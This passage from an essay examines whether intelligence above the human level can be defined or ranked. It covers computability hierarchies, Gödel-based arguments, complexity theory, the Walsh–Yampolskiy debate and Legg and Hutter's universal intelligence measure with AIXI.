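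The mathematics is right, but it only rules out a general solution. The hard part of the five-state case was proving that the other machines never stop, and researchers found ways to do it. Running the 47 million steps takes a modern computer less than a second. The six-state case needs more ideas for such proofs. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Mathematicians expect that this never happens but do not know how to prove it.

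An AI system that proved the five-state busy beaver value, and then settled the six-state and seven-state cases, would be an extraordinary mathematician. But it would not move up in Wiedermann's ranking, because an ordinary Turing machine could also solve those cases by looking up the answers in a table, which can hold any finite number of busy beaver values.

### Superintelligence by definition

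In his abstract, Wiedermann defines superintelligence as any level of intelligence above the human one. In his conclusion, he equates it with the ability to solve problems that the human mind can't solve even in principle. He then argues that people and machines face the same limits of computability, so no machine can be superintelligent. The only promising way around these limits that he mentions is the speculative idea of computing with the physics of black holes.

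This argument depends on what can be solved in principle, given unlimited time and paper. The rules of chess allow only finitely many positions, so a beginner with those resources could work out a perfect move in any of them. By that standard, the beginner, Kasparov and the machine that beat him all solve the same problem. The same is true of proving any theorem that has a proof, since a patient person could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a proof.

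Wiedermann accepts that future systems will solve the problems that people can solve "substantially faster and more reliably". A machine that did a century of research in an afternoon without making a mistake would therefore not be a superintelligence in his sense. If it was also better than people at every kind of research, it would be one in almost everyone else's sense, including Good's and Chalmers's. At the start of his paper, Wiedermann quotes Kurzweil's forecast that nonbiological intelligence will become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human civilisation. A result about computability classes can't refute that forecast, because it is a claim about quantity.

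The definition is defensible because it picks out the one kind of superiority that extra time can't make up for, and it avoids the arbitrary scales that trouble other rankings. But it leaves out the large differences in intelligence between people, all of which disappear if everyone has unlimited time, paper and patience.

### Language models in the hierarchy

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen later applied the same theory to the neural networks behind chatbots in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024). They argue that a fixed language model, one that no longer changes after training, is equivalent to a finite transducer. The model has finitely many configurations because its parameters take up a finite number of bits and its context window, the text it works on, has limited length. They treat the model as deterministic, so any random choice among possible next words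 comes from outside the model.

Conversely, for any deterministic finite transducer and any maximum input length, the paper describes a language model that imitates the transducer on inputs up to that length. The model's "words" are the transducer's rules, and predicting the next word means finding the one rule that applies to the current state and symbol. The paper describes itself as "pre-formal" and gives most of its proofs only in outline, but the finiteness argument is simple enough to be convincing.

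The equivalence applies equally to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which couldn't keep a story coherent for long, and to today's most capable model, so it doesn't rank language models. In 2024, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen thought these models' finite nature helped to explain why they did badly at tasks such as simple arithmetic and planning. Models have since become much better at both, although each fixed version is still a finite transducer.

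Counting the models' states, as in the hierarchy of automata, would separate them by their dimensions, regardless of what they have learned. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context window of 1,024 tokens, so its window can hold about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different sequences of tokens. A model with a longer window can hold more, but an untrained copy of GPT-2, which produces gibberish, can hold just as many as the trained one.

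External memory doesn't separate them either. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen cite work by the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans, who showed that a language model that can read and write an external memory can simulate any Turing machine. With unlimited memory, any model that can follow the instructions reaches the Turing machine's level, and none goes beyond it.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen do find more power in an endless succession of models, each taking over from the one before. They show that such a lineage is equivalent to an interactive Turing machine with advice, and they call its power "super-Turing". They mean that no interactive Turing machine without advice can simulate every such lineage, because the changes from one model to the next need not follow any computable rule. They add that the term doesn't mean a lineage can solve undecidable problems.

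But an endless lineage of models can follow no computable rule without being more intelligent. For example, the lineage would almost certainly be uncomputable if each new model had the result of one more coin toss built into it. The extra power also requires infinitely many models. AI companies will only ever release finitely many, and a single ordinary program could contain them all.

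## Must a mind above the human level compute what no Turing machine can?

Under Wiedermann's definition, a superintelligence can solve problems that people can't solve even in principle. A person with unlimited paper and patience can carry out any Turing machine's steps by hand, so such a mind would have to compute something no Turing machine can. Others think there is no higher kind of mind, because people and computers can already run every program and differ only in speed and memory. Minds might also differ in level while computing only what Turing machines can, because some need far fewer steps than others to reach an answer.

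### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers think that human minds already exceed Turing machines. Their best-known argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. He showed that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply) that covers basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic. The philosopher John Lucas applied the theorem to minds in 1961, and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) restates his argument. According to the argument, if a mind were equivalent to a formal system M, there would be a true sentence that M could not prove. But people can see that this sentence is true, so the mind is not M.

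Penrose developed the argument in terms of programs. Suppose a program M captures every method by which people can prove that a program never stops. M takes the text of any program, searches for a proof that the program runs for ever when given its own text, and stops if it finds one. Suppose also that M is reliable, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. Now give M its own text. If M stopped, it would have accepted a false proof that it runs for ever. So M never stops. People can follow this reasoning and know that M never stops, but M never finds a proof of it. So M does not capture every human method after all.

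The standard reply is that this reasoning works only for someone who knows that M is reliable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960, a year before Lucas published his argument. M can also prove that if it is reliable, it runs for ever on its own text. To remove the "if", it would have to prove its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can do so. People would face the same difficulty with a program that described their own mathematical thinking. It might be billions of lines long, and reading it would not tell them whether it ever leads to a contradiction. They could be confident that it never does and still be wrong, as Gottlob Frege was about his axioms for arithmetic, from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in 1902.

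Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that their considered beliefs are sound. In a commentary on Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Chalmers replied that assuming we know we are sound leads to a contradiction, whether or not minds are computers. For example, suppose Ada knows that all her beliefs are true, and she considers the sentence "Ada will never believe this sentence". If she believed it, it would be false, so she concludes that she will never believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she now believes it, which makes it false.

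Everyone else can believe the sentence about Ada, but this does not make them more intelligent than she is. Similarly, a second program with the extra axiom that M is consistent can prove the sentence that M cannot. It ranks above M by what it can prove, but it is still a Turing machine.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) holds that only a mathematical proof could show that thinking is not computable, and that no attempted proof has been generally accepted. He also thinks such a proof may be impossible, because "cognition" is an informal notion and proofs deal with formal ones. If so, the lack of a proof is weaker evidence that minds are computable than it first appears. But the argument from Gödel's theorem has a more specific flaw, since it requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent.

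### Bringsjord's objection to the explosion

The logician Selmer Bringsjord also believes that people exceed Turing machines. In *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012), he used classes of machines to attack Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. By Chalmers's account, M2 is the class of Turing machines and M3 is a class of more powerful machines. A machine in M3 might, for example, solve the halting problem by running a program for infinitely many steps and then reporting whether it had stopped.

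Bringsjord's main argument, with the assumption that Chalmers finds in it made explicit, has four steps:

1. The AI that people build will be in M2.
2. A machine in M2 can never create a machine in M3.
3. AI++, the machine far above the most intelligent human, would have to be in M3.
4. So no series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will reach AI++, and one of Chalmers's premises is false.

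The second step is plausible if creating a machine means writing a program. When one program writes another and runs it, the two together form one longer computation that a Turing machine could also perform. Bringsjord also argues that people are in M3 and AI can only ever be in M2, so AI will not even reach the human level.

Chalmers rejects the third step of Bringsjord's argument. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be in M2, although they differ enormously in intelligence in the ordinary sense. Nothing in the argument suggests that any human is near the top of M2, so machines that compute only what Turing machines can may be able to far exceed Einstein's intelligence.

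Chalmers also doubts the second step. The theorem behind it covers machines that only compute, but an AI with laboratories could experiment on the physical world. If nature contains uncomputable processes, the AI might send computable instructions to equipment that builds a device to exploit those processes. Parents similarly produce a child's brain without working out how to build one.

Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people are in M3. If they were, brains would have to use some uncomputable natural process, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same process in a machine. Bringsjord's second argument therefore also needs the premise that people can exceed Turing machines but can never build anything that does.

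After these replies, Bringsjord's case depends on evidence that people are in M3. He has offered several arguments for this, and on his website he still directs visitors to one of them, a "modal argument for hypercomputing minds". The *Publication List* (2022) of the RAIR Lab, his research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, includes another from 2006, based on the busy beaver problem. Its central premise is that if people can find the busy beaver number for *n* states, they can eventually find it for *n* + 1. They would then be able to find every busy beaver number, which no Turing machine can do.

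The five-state case, solved in 2024, fits this premise but gives little reason to expect success in every later case. Researchers have designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. To find the busy beaver number for that many states, people would need to know whether this machine stops, and therefore whether the axioms are consistent. If the axioms are consistent, their consistency can't be proved from them. People could adopt stronger axioms, but would then need to know that those were consistent too. Bringsjord's premise, like Lucas's, assumes that people have knowledge nobody has shown them to have.

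### Is hypercomputation possible?

Hypercomputation is the supposed ability to compute what no Turing machine can. The logician Martin Davis called it a myth in 2004. One of his targets was a proposed neural network whose connection strengths are numbers with infinitely many digits. He objected that such designs produce uncomputable results only because their designers build in something uncomputable, which in this network is the digits. The same objection applies to Wiedermann's machines with advice, which get all their extra power from a list that nobody knows how to obtain.

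Another problem is that testing alone could not show that a machine computes more than a Turing machine can. Suppose engineers had a box that seemed to solve the halting problem. They could confirm that a program stops by running it, but they would have no general way to confirm that one never stops. And however many questions the box answered correctly, an ordinary computer with a table of those answers would pass the same test. Physicists might still have good theoretical reasons to trust the box.

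Davis's criticism does not prove that hypercomputation is physically impossible, and Bringsjord and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu replied to it in 2012 with *The Myth of "The Myth of Hypercomputation"*. Levels above the Turing machine do exist in mathematics, and Steinhart's *Logically Possible Machines* uses set theory to define a hierarchy that includes them. But nobody has built a machine that belongs at one of those levels or shown that a person does.

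### If people are already universal

In 1936 Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine and imitates it. A person with a pencil can do the same. The Church–Turing thesis adds that people following fixed rules can compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. As *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) states the thesis, a person with unlimited resources can compute a function on the whole numbers if and only if some Turing machine can.

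The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand whatever any mind can understand. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people could close those gaps with computers of their own, so no kind of mind would be above the human one.

Yampolskiy uses the Church–Turing thesis to answer an objection by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Human intelligence is one part of a wide range from cockroaches through mice to people, and people vary, so it is unclear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the most intelligent one. Walsh suggested that AI might humble us as Copernicus and Darwin did, by showing that our intelligence is nothing special.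 He also rejected the argument that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. That argument assumes its own conclusion, that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start the runaway process.

Yampolskiy replied that some experts, including Kurzweil in an early book, treat the human level as special because of the Church–Turing thesis, not out of vanity. The thesis makes people equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which is special because it can imitate every other Turing machine. But this reply doesn't help the case for an explosion. With unlimited memory, the IBM computer that Kurzweil used in 1968 would also have been universal, so machines reached this threshold long ago without an intelligence explosion. And no Turing machine can compute more than a universal one, so the human level is a ceiling, with no higher level of computing power for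 an explosion to reach.

Deutsch's claim is harder to test because understanding, unlike computing, has no agreed formal definition. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't establish his claim. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as Carlsmith estimated, a person imitating it on paper at one operation per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thinking. She could also follow the rules without understanding any of the thoughts. Deutsch might reply that a good explanation would spare her the work, but someone would have to find one short enough to follow in a human lifetime.

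Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory aren't the only differences that matter. A child who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time does 99 additions. Another child notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each total 101, and does one multiplication. The second child doesn't need a faster or larger brain. The first could learn the trick, as Deutsch would point out, but until then the second can do in seconds what takes the first several minutes.

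### Levels of efficiency

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps a problem requires grows with its size. For example, if sorting *n* items takes *n*² steps, doubling the number of items quadruples the number of steps. Step counts such as *n*² and *n*³ grow polynomially, while 2ⁿ grows exponentially, doubling whenever *n* increases by one.

Suppose a courier has *n* parcels, with weights that run to many decimal places, and wants to know whether any selection of them adds up exactly to a given total. Each parcel is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ selections to check. Every ten extra parcels multiply that number by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parcels in the same time.

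The table shows the largest problem a computer can finish in an hour at a billion steps a second, and how much that size increases with more speed.

| Steps needed for *n* items | A billion steps a second | A thousand times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 1.9 million items | 60 million | 1.9 billion |
| *n*³ | 15,000 items | 153,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2ⁿ | 41 items | 51 | 61 |

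A better method can help more than a millionfold increase in speed. The courier can split 80 parcels into two groups of 40, list every total weight each group can produce, and look for a pair of totals, one from each list, that adds up to the required weight. Each list has 2⁴⁰ entries, so the search takes roughly as long as checking every selection of 41 parcels, but it needs room to store about a trillion totals. In that time, a computer a million times faster could check every selection of only 61 parcels.

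This new method still takes exponential time, about 2^(n/2) steps. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works for every set of parcels, or proved that there isn't one. Whether such a method exists is a form of the P versus NP problem, the best-known open problem in computer science.

Other differences in computing time are not in doubt. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that sufficiently more time always allows Turing machines to solve more problems. For example, a machine can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps that none can solve in about *n*². The problems that computers can solve therefore have infinitely many levels of difficulty, none of which involves an uncomputable list or infinite process.

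These levels rank problems, though, and ranking minds requires a further argument. A computer that runs the same program a thousand times faster still needs a number of steps proportional to *n*², so it doesn't move to a higher complexity class. Speed matters only when the ranking sets a time limit, as the table does. One machine could then rank above another if it solved larger problems within the hour. But it might handle more parcels and fewer delivery routes than the other machine, so this ranking is only a partial order.

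### Walsh's objection from complexity

Walsh argued that even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. For a problem much harder than the courier's, one that takes 2^(2^n) steps, a machine that can just manage five items must become about four billion times faster to manage six. If speed doubles every sixteen months, that would take about 43 years, and reaching seven items would take another 85. Walsh added that no amount of speed makes undecidable problems decidable.

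Yampolskiy accepts this last point but replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems. There are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty, and a machine could be far better than people at those. This is the right answer to Walsh and Wiedermann, because people can't solve the halting problem either, so a machine could fail to solve it and still be more intelligent than they are.

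Yampolskiy also suggests, less convincingly, that different kinds of computer, such as quantum computers or perhaps hypercomputers, could avoid most of the limits. But a quantum computer can solve only the problems that a Turing machine can. In an unstructured search, it reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(n/2). It can therefore handle about twice as many items in the same number of steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

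Complexity theory is also a weaker guide to practical difficulty than the table suggests. As Walsh concedes, many of its results concern the worst case, and AI researchers often use heuristics, methods that usually work but come without a guarantee. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and proved it was the shortest, without the hopeless task of checking every possible route. But Walsh is also right that heuristics have limits. In one standard logic problem, random guesses satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more, even when a perfect solution exists, so a superintelligence might do little better than random guessing on the hardest examples.

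### Would a faster dog play chess?

Walsh adapts Vinge's example of a dog to argue that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a faster dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He grants that faster computers have helped AI learn from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

Yampolskiy replies that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. He adds that nobody has run the experiment with an accurately simulated dog, and that with thousands of years of training the dog might learn to play decently. He also notes that some people with little brain tissue have nearly normal abilities, which suggests to him that brains are more general than their specialised parts imply. His last example is the Intel 286 processor, which is too slow for live speech recognition but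 could do it if it ran faster.

The processor example works because someone has already written the speech recognition program. Speed helps a machine that has the right program but lacks the time to run it. The dog has no chess program, so its brain would have to learn one, and thousands of years would help only if it could remember enough of what it learned. Walsh is too confident that the dog couldn't learn chess, but Yampolskiy's analogy assumes without argument that it could.

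Walsh thinks a stronger objection is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own ability to do it. He wrote in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that people had made every improvement to the learning method. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research. But he calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's, because nobody knows whether such self-improvement is possible. Anthropic's engineers now use AI to help develop its successors, although how much it helps is uncertain.

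Walsh also warns of diminishing returns, the structural threat that Chalmers took most seriously, and Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. Both accept that physical laws set some limit on intelligence, but neither can show how far above the human level it lies. They disagree less than their titles suggest, since Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway growth would follow.

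### What Kurzweil's forecasts need

Kurzweil's forecasts would fail if minds above the human level had to compute what no Turing machine can, because faster computers still couldn't compute it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he responds to the objection that computers can't solve some problems. He says that people can't solve them in general either, and that machines can make the same educated guesses as people. He therefore doesn't need to claim that superior minds compute more than Turing machines can.

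Deutsch's view is compatible with Kurzweil's numbers, which are all quantities of computing. It also fits Kurzweil's expectation that people will extend their own minds with machines. But on this view, a mind a million times faster is still a human kind of mind, and saying that machines will rise to higher levels means only that they will get more speed and memory.

Kurzweil's claim that machines will become more intelligent, and not only faster, requires levels of efficiency within what Turing machines can compute. Such levels exist, and machines could climb them with better programs as well as better hardware. But how much better hardware helps depends on the problem. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, it will grow about 20,000-fold between 2026 and 2045. For the same money and in the same time, a machine could then handle about 27 times as many items if a problem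 with *n* items takes *n*³ steps, but only 14 more items if it takes 2ⁿ steps. Kurzweil's own formula, in which computing power grows much faster, would still add only 24 items in the 2ⁿ case. Exponential growth in computing power therefore implies exponential growth in what machines can do on some problems and slow, steady growth on others, unless someone finds better methods.

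## Can performance across all environments give a single scale?

If one machine handles more parcels an hour and another handles more delivery routes, neither ranks above the other until someone decides how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to weight every task that a computer could set. They base each task's weight on the length of the shortest program for it, then add up an agent's weighted results to get one number.

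### How the score works

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, always guessing one head is right half the time, which is the best any agent can do. If the coins are biased, an agent that counts the results can learn to do better. Anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far can be an agent, including a person pressing keys.

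When rewards are added up, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds an action that earns 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has 900 and the second 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by including only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. How much early and late rewards count then depends on the environment, and an agent's expected total is always between 0 and 1.

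The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no much shorter program will reproduce it. A program can also describe an environment, so environments have complexities too. With K(μ) for the complexity of an environment μ, and V(π, μ) for the total reward that an agent π can expect there, the agent's universal intelligence is

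Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. But anyone who rejects it needs another set of unequal weights, since infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total.

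The score ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that records which action has worked best after each observation scores higher, and one that also remembers the previous round scores higher still. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, ranks below the agent that only records which actions work best, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

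### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent 1 expects a reward of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, and agent 2 expects 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. If A has a complexity of 1 bit and B has a complexity of 3 bits, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so agent 1 scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.475. The last column shows the scores if the complexities are exchanged.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if K(A) = 1, K(B) = 3 | Score if K(A) = 3, K(B) = 1 |
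|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The order reverses, although neither agent behaves any differently.

Complexities can change like this because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, for example, a program for the chess environment takes only a few bits. Legg and Hutter measure length on a fixed universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. They point out that changing the reference machine changes complexities by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other.

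For a string of a trillion bits, a constant of 20 bits hardly matters. But in the score, 20 extra bits make an environment's weight about a million times smaller. In the example above, a change of two bits in each complexity reversed the order.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any agent, there is an environment that gives no reward for ever if the first action is the one that agent takes, and the maximum reward for ever if it is any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine the chosen agent scores at most 0.001, however well it does elsewhere, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The change of machine is small by the usual standard, since it is equivalent to making the program for every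 other environment about ten bits longer. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

Without weights, one agent would rank above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some computable environment leads them to that situation and then rewards only the first agent's choice. Another does the same but rewards only the second's. Any ranking of agents therefore comes entirely from the weights.

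Leike and Hutter concluded that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". They call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural and hope that a natural one can be found. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to find one by weighting universal machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but he proved that no stable set of weights exists. Nobody would choose a programming language designed to penalize one particular first move, and agents with very different abilities may well keep their order in all the languages that engineers use, though there is no proof of this. For agents of similar ability, the order could easily depend on the language.

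### A maximum that no machine reaches

Once someone has fixed a reference machine, every agent has a numerical score, so the scores give a total order. No agent can score higher than AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had defined earlier, if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, weights each one by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

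AIXI can do badly with a different reference machine. It may start out almost certain that departing from some routine will end all reward, and so never try anything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration reduces this problem. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Extra exploration makes a better agent, but the score still depends on the reference machine.

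AIXI is not computable, so no program reaches the maximum. But Leike and Hutter showed that programs can come as close to it as one likes. Only finitely many early rounds matter much to the score, so a program could store AIXI's choices for those rounds in a table and do anything afterwards. The table would be impossibly large in practice, because with ten possible observations per round, 100 rounds would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

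This result contrasts with Wiedermann's hierarchy, which places a machine on a higher level if it can compute something no Turing machine can. On the universal intelligence scale, AIXI also scores above every Turing machine, but some Turing machines come arbitrarily close to its score.

A maximum score also limits what "times more intelligent" can mean. Leike and Hutter think it natural to choose a reference machine on which random behaviour scores 1/2. On such a scale, no agent is even twice as intelligent as one that acts at random, so the scale cannot represent Kurzweil's scientists who are 1,000 times more intelligent than today's.

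In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) grants that an upper bound seems to rule out an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. He imagines a world that consists only of chess, in which perfect play has intelligence 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence t. Intelligence then reaches 1 at time 1, with no explosion. If someone measured the same programs by 1/(1 − t) instead, their intelligence would become infinite at time 1. Hutter prefers the original scale because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly better than one at t. This is an intuition about chess programs, and the score itself is no basis for preferring either scale.

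He also suggests that among agents that are all close to AIXI, the one with the slightly higher score might win every contest for resources, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. The effects of intelligence could then explode even though the score barely changed.

### Faster thinking on the same scale

Universal intelligence does not depend on how long an agent takes to think. The environment waits for each action, so two programs that always choose the same actions get the same score even if one is a million times faster. Faster computing raises the score only if it leads to different actions.

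Hutter explains why faster computing might not feel like greater intelligence. He imagines a virtual world inhabited by software minds. If the computers running it speed up, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, and nothing changes for them except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the speed became infinite at a finite date, they would live through an endless future before that date without becoming any more intelligent. If the extra computing power supported more inhabitants instead, each would still have limited computing power. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter doubts that this effect grows without limit.

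Outside observers would see the inhabitants speed up until events became too fast to follow. They could record events and replay them slowly until their recording equipment also fell behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a highly efficient society might look like noise too. In his scenario, neither the inhabitants nor the observers would experience an intelligence explosion.

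The result is different if the agent speeds up but its environment doesn't. The agent then has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, although there may be a limit to how much it can get out of the same information. Many planning programs give better answers with more computing time, but in realistic learning problems they often stop improving before they reach the best answer. Hutter concludes that there is no clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

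Hutter's own theory includes a case in which more computing does guarantee better decisions. In a 2005 book he described AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps per action. He proved that, under some technical conditions, no other agent within those limits does better. But AIXI*tl* has to try about 2^*l* programs for every action, so each extra bit of length doubles the computation. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, the same money will allow programs only about 14 bits longer in 2045 than in 2026, which is less than two characters of text. Practical AI systems use far more efficient methods, but these have no comparable guarantee.

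### Where people are on the scale

Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. People should learn the simplest environments quickly, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, which may not help in an arbitrary environment. They wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might score as well as people. Like Chalmers, Hutter suspects that people are far below the maximum, but he can't rule out that we are already close to it.

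In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to measure this by designing an "anytime" test for people, animals and machines of any speed. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. They used environments in which random actions earn nothing on average, and adjusted the difficulty of the exercises to the subject's performance. An examiner can stop the test at any time and still have an estimate, which gets more accurate the longer the test lasts.

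In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The people and the algorithm got similar scores. The likely reason is that small artificial environments make little use of what people are good at, such as language and knowledge of the physical world, as Legg and Hutter had suspected. So the scores are hardly evidence that Q-learning had reached the human level.

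*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, doesn't try to find the human score. It uses universal intelligence to support the idea of a continuum from human-level machines through superintelligence to AIXI, and says that the score isn't meant literally. It defines its levels by comparison with people. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The paper specifies a year because better tools let people do more, which would otherwise keep raising the human level.

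Genewein and colleagues also argue that AIXI is fairly compared with a language model's design and training method, not with the trained model, because AIXI starts with no experience and learns as it goes. It is similarly unclear what to score in people, since a newborn baby and an adult with a doctorate would presumably get very different scores. There may therefore be no single human level on this scale, even if the reference machine is settled.

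### Other ways to define a scale

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that easy environments count for too much in the score. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), he proposed a game in which the agent tries to predict an opponent's next symbol and the opponent tries to be unpredictable. He arranged the opponents in larger and larger sets, each allowing computing time to grow faster as the game goes on. An agent's level is the highest set in which it learns to predict every opponent.

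Every program has a finite level in this hierarchy, because some opponent with only a little more computing time can simulate the program and always do the opposite of what it predicts. But there is no highest level, because a program with enough time can simulate all the opponents in a given set until it finds one that fits its observations.

Hibbard's hierarchy therefore has unlimited levels above any given mind and a connection with computing, both of which a formal basis for the Singularity would need. But the connection is to how fast computing time grows during the game, so a faster computer stays at the same level, just as it stays in the same complexity class. The numbering of the levels is also arbitrary because it depends on which growth rates are on Hibbard's list. Later measures based on ordinal numbers try to avoid this weakness.

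Recent work has mostly changed what goes into the sum or replaced the sum. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) keeps a weighted sum but limits it to a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight and a result between 0 and 1. This sum can be calculated, and it depends on the hardware as well as the program. But whoever writes the list also chooses the weights, so the total depends on those choices.

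*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given examples, and uses a family of tests to judge how closely the two match. Universal intelligence is then a special case in which the concept is behaviour that maximises reward. This definition is broader than universal intelligence, but the result depends on the choice of tests instead of the choice of reference machine.

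*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also uses Kolmogorov complexity, but to measure what it calls intelligence density. It suggests that people estimate this informally by ruling out things like rocks that obviously lack the capacity, noticing how many different correct responses a system gives, and checking whether each response adds something new or only rephrases an earlier one. The paper rejects the objection that it merely redefines intelligence, on the grounds that no agreed definition exists. That is a fair defence, but it also means there is no agreed way to choose between the many competing definitions.

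In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo developed the C-test, in which people or machines continue series of letters. The difficulty of each series depends on a version of Kolmogorov complexity. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test for "supraintelligence" that uses language models as its reference.

### Can a program find another program's level?

Even with an agreed scale, there might be no general way to find a program's place on it. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about traits that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. If some programs have such a trait and others don't, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it.

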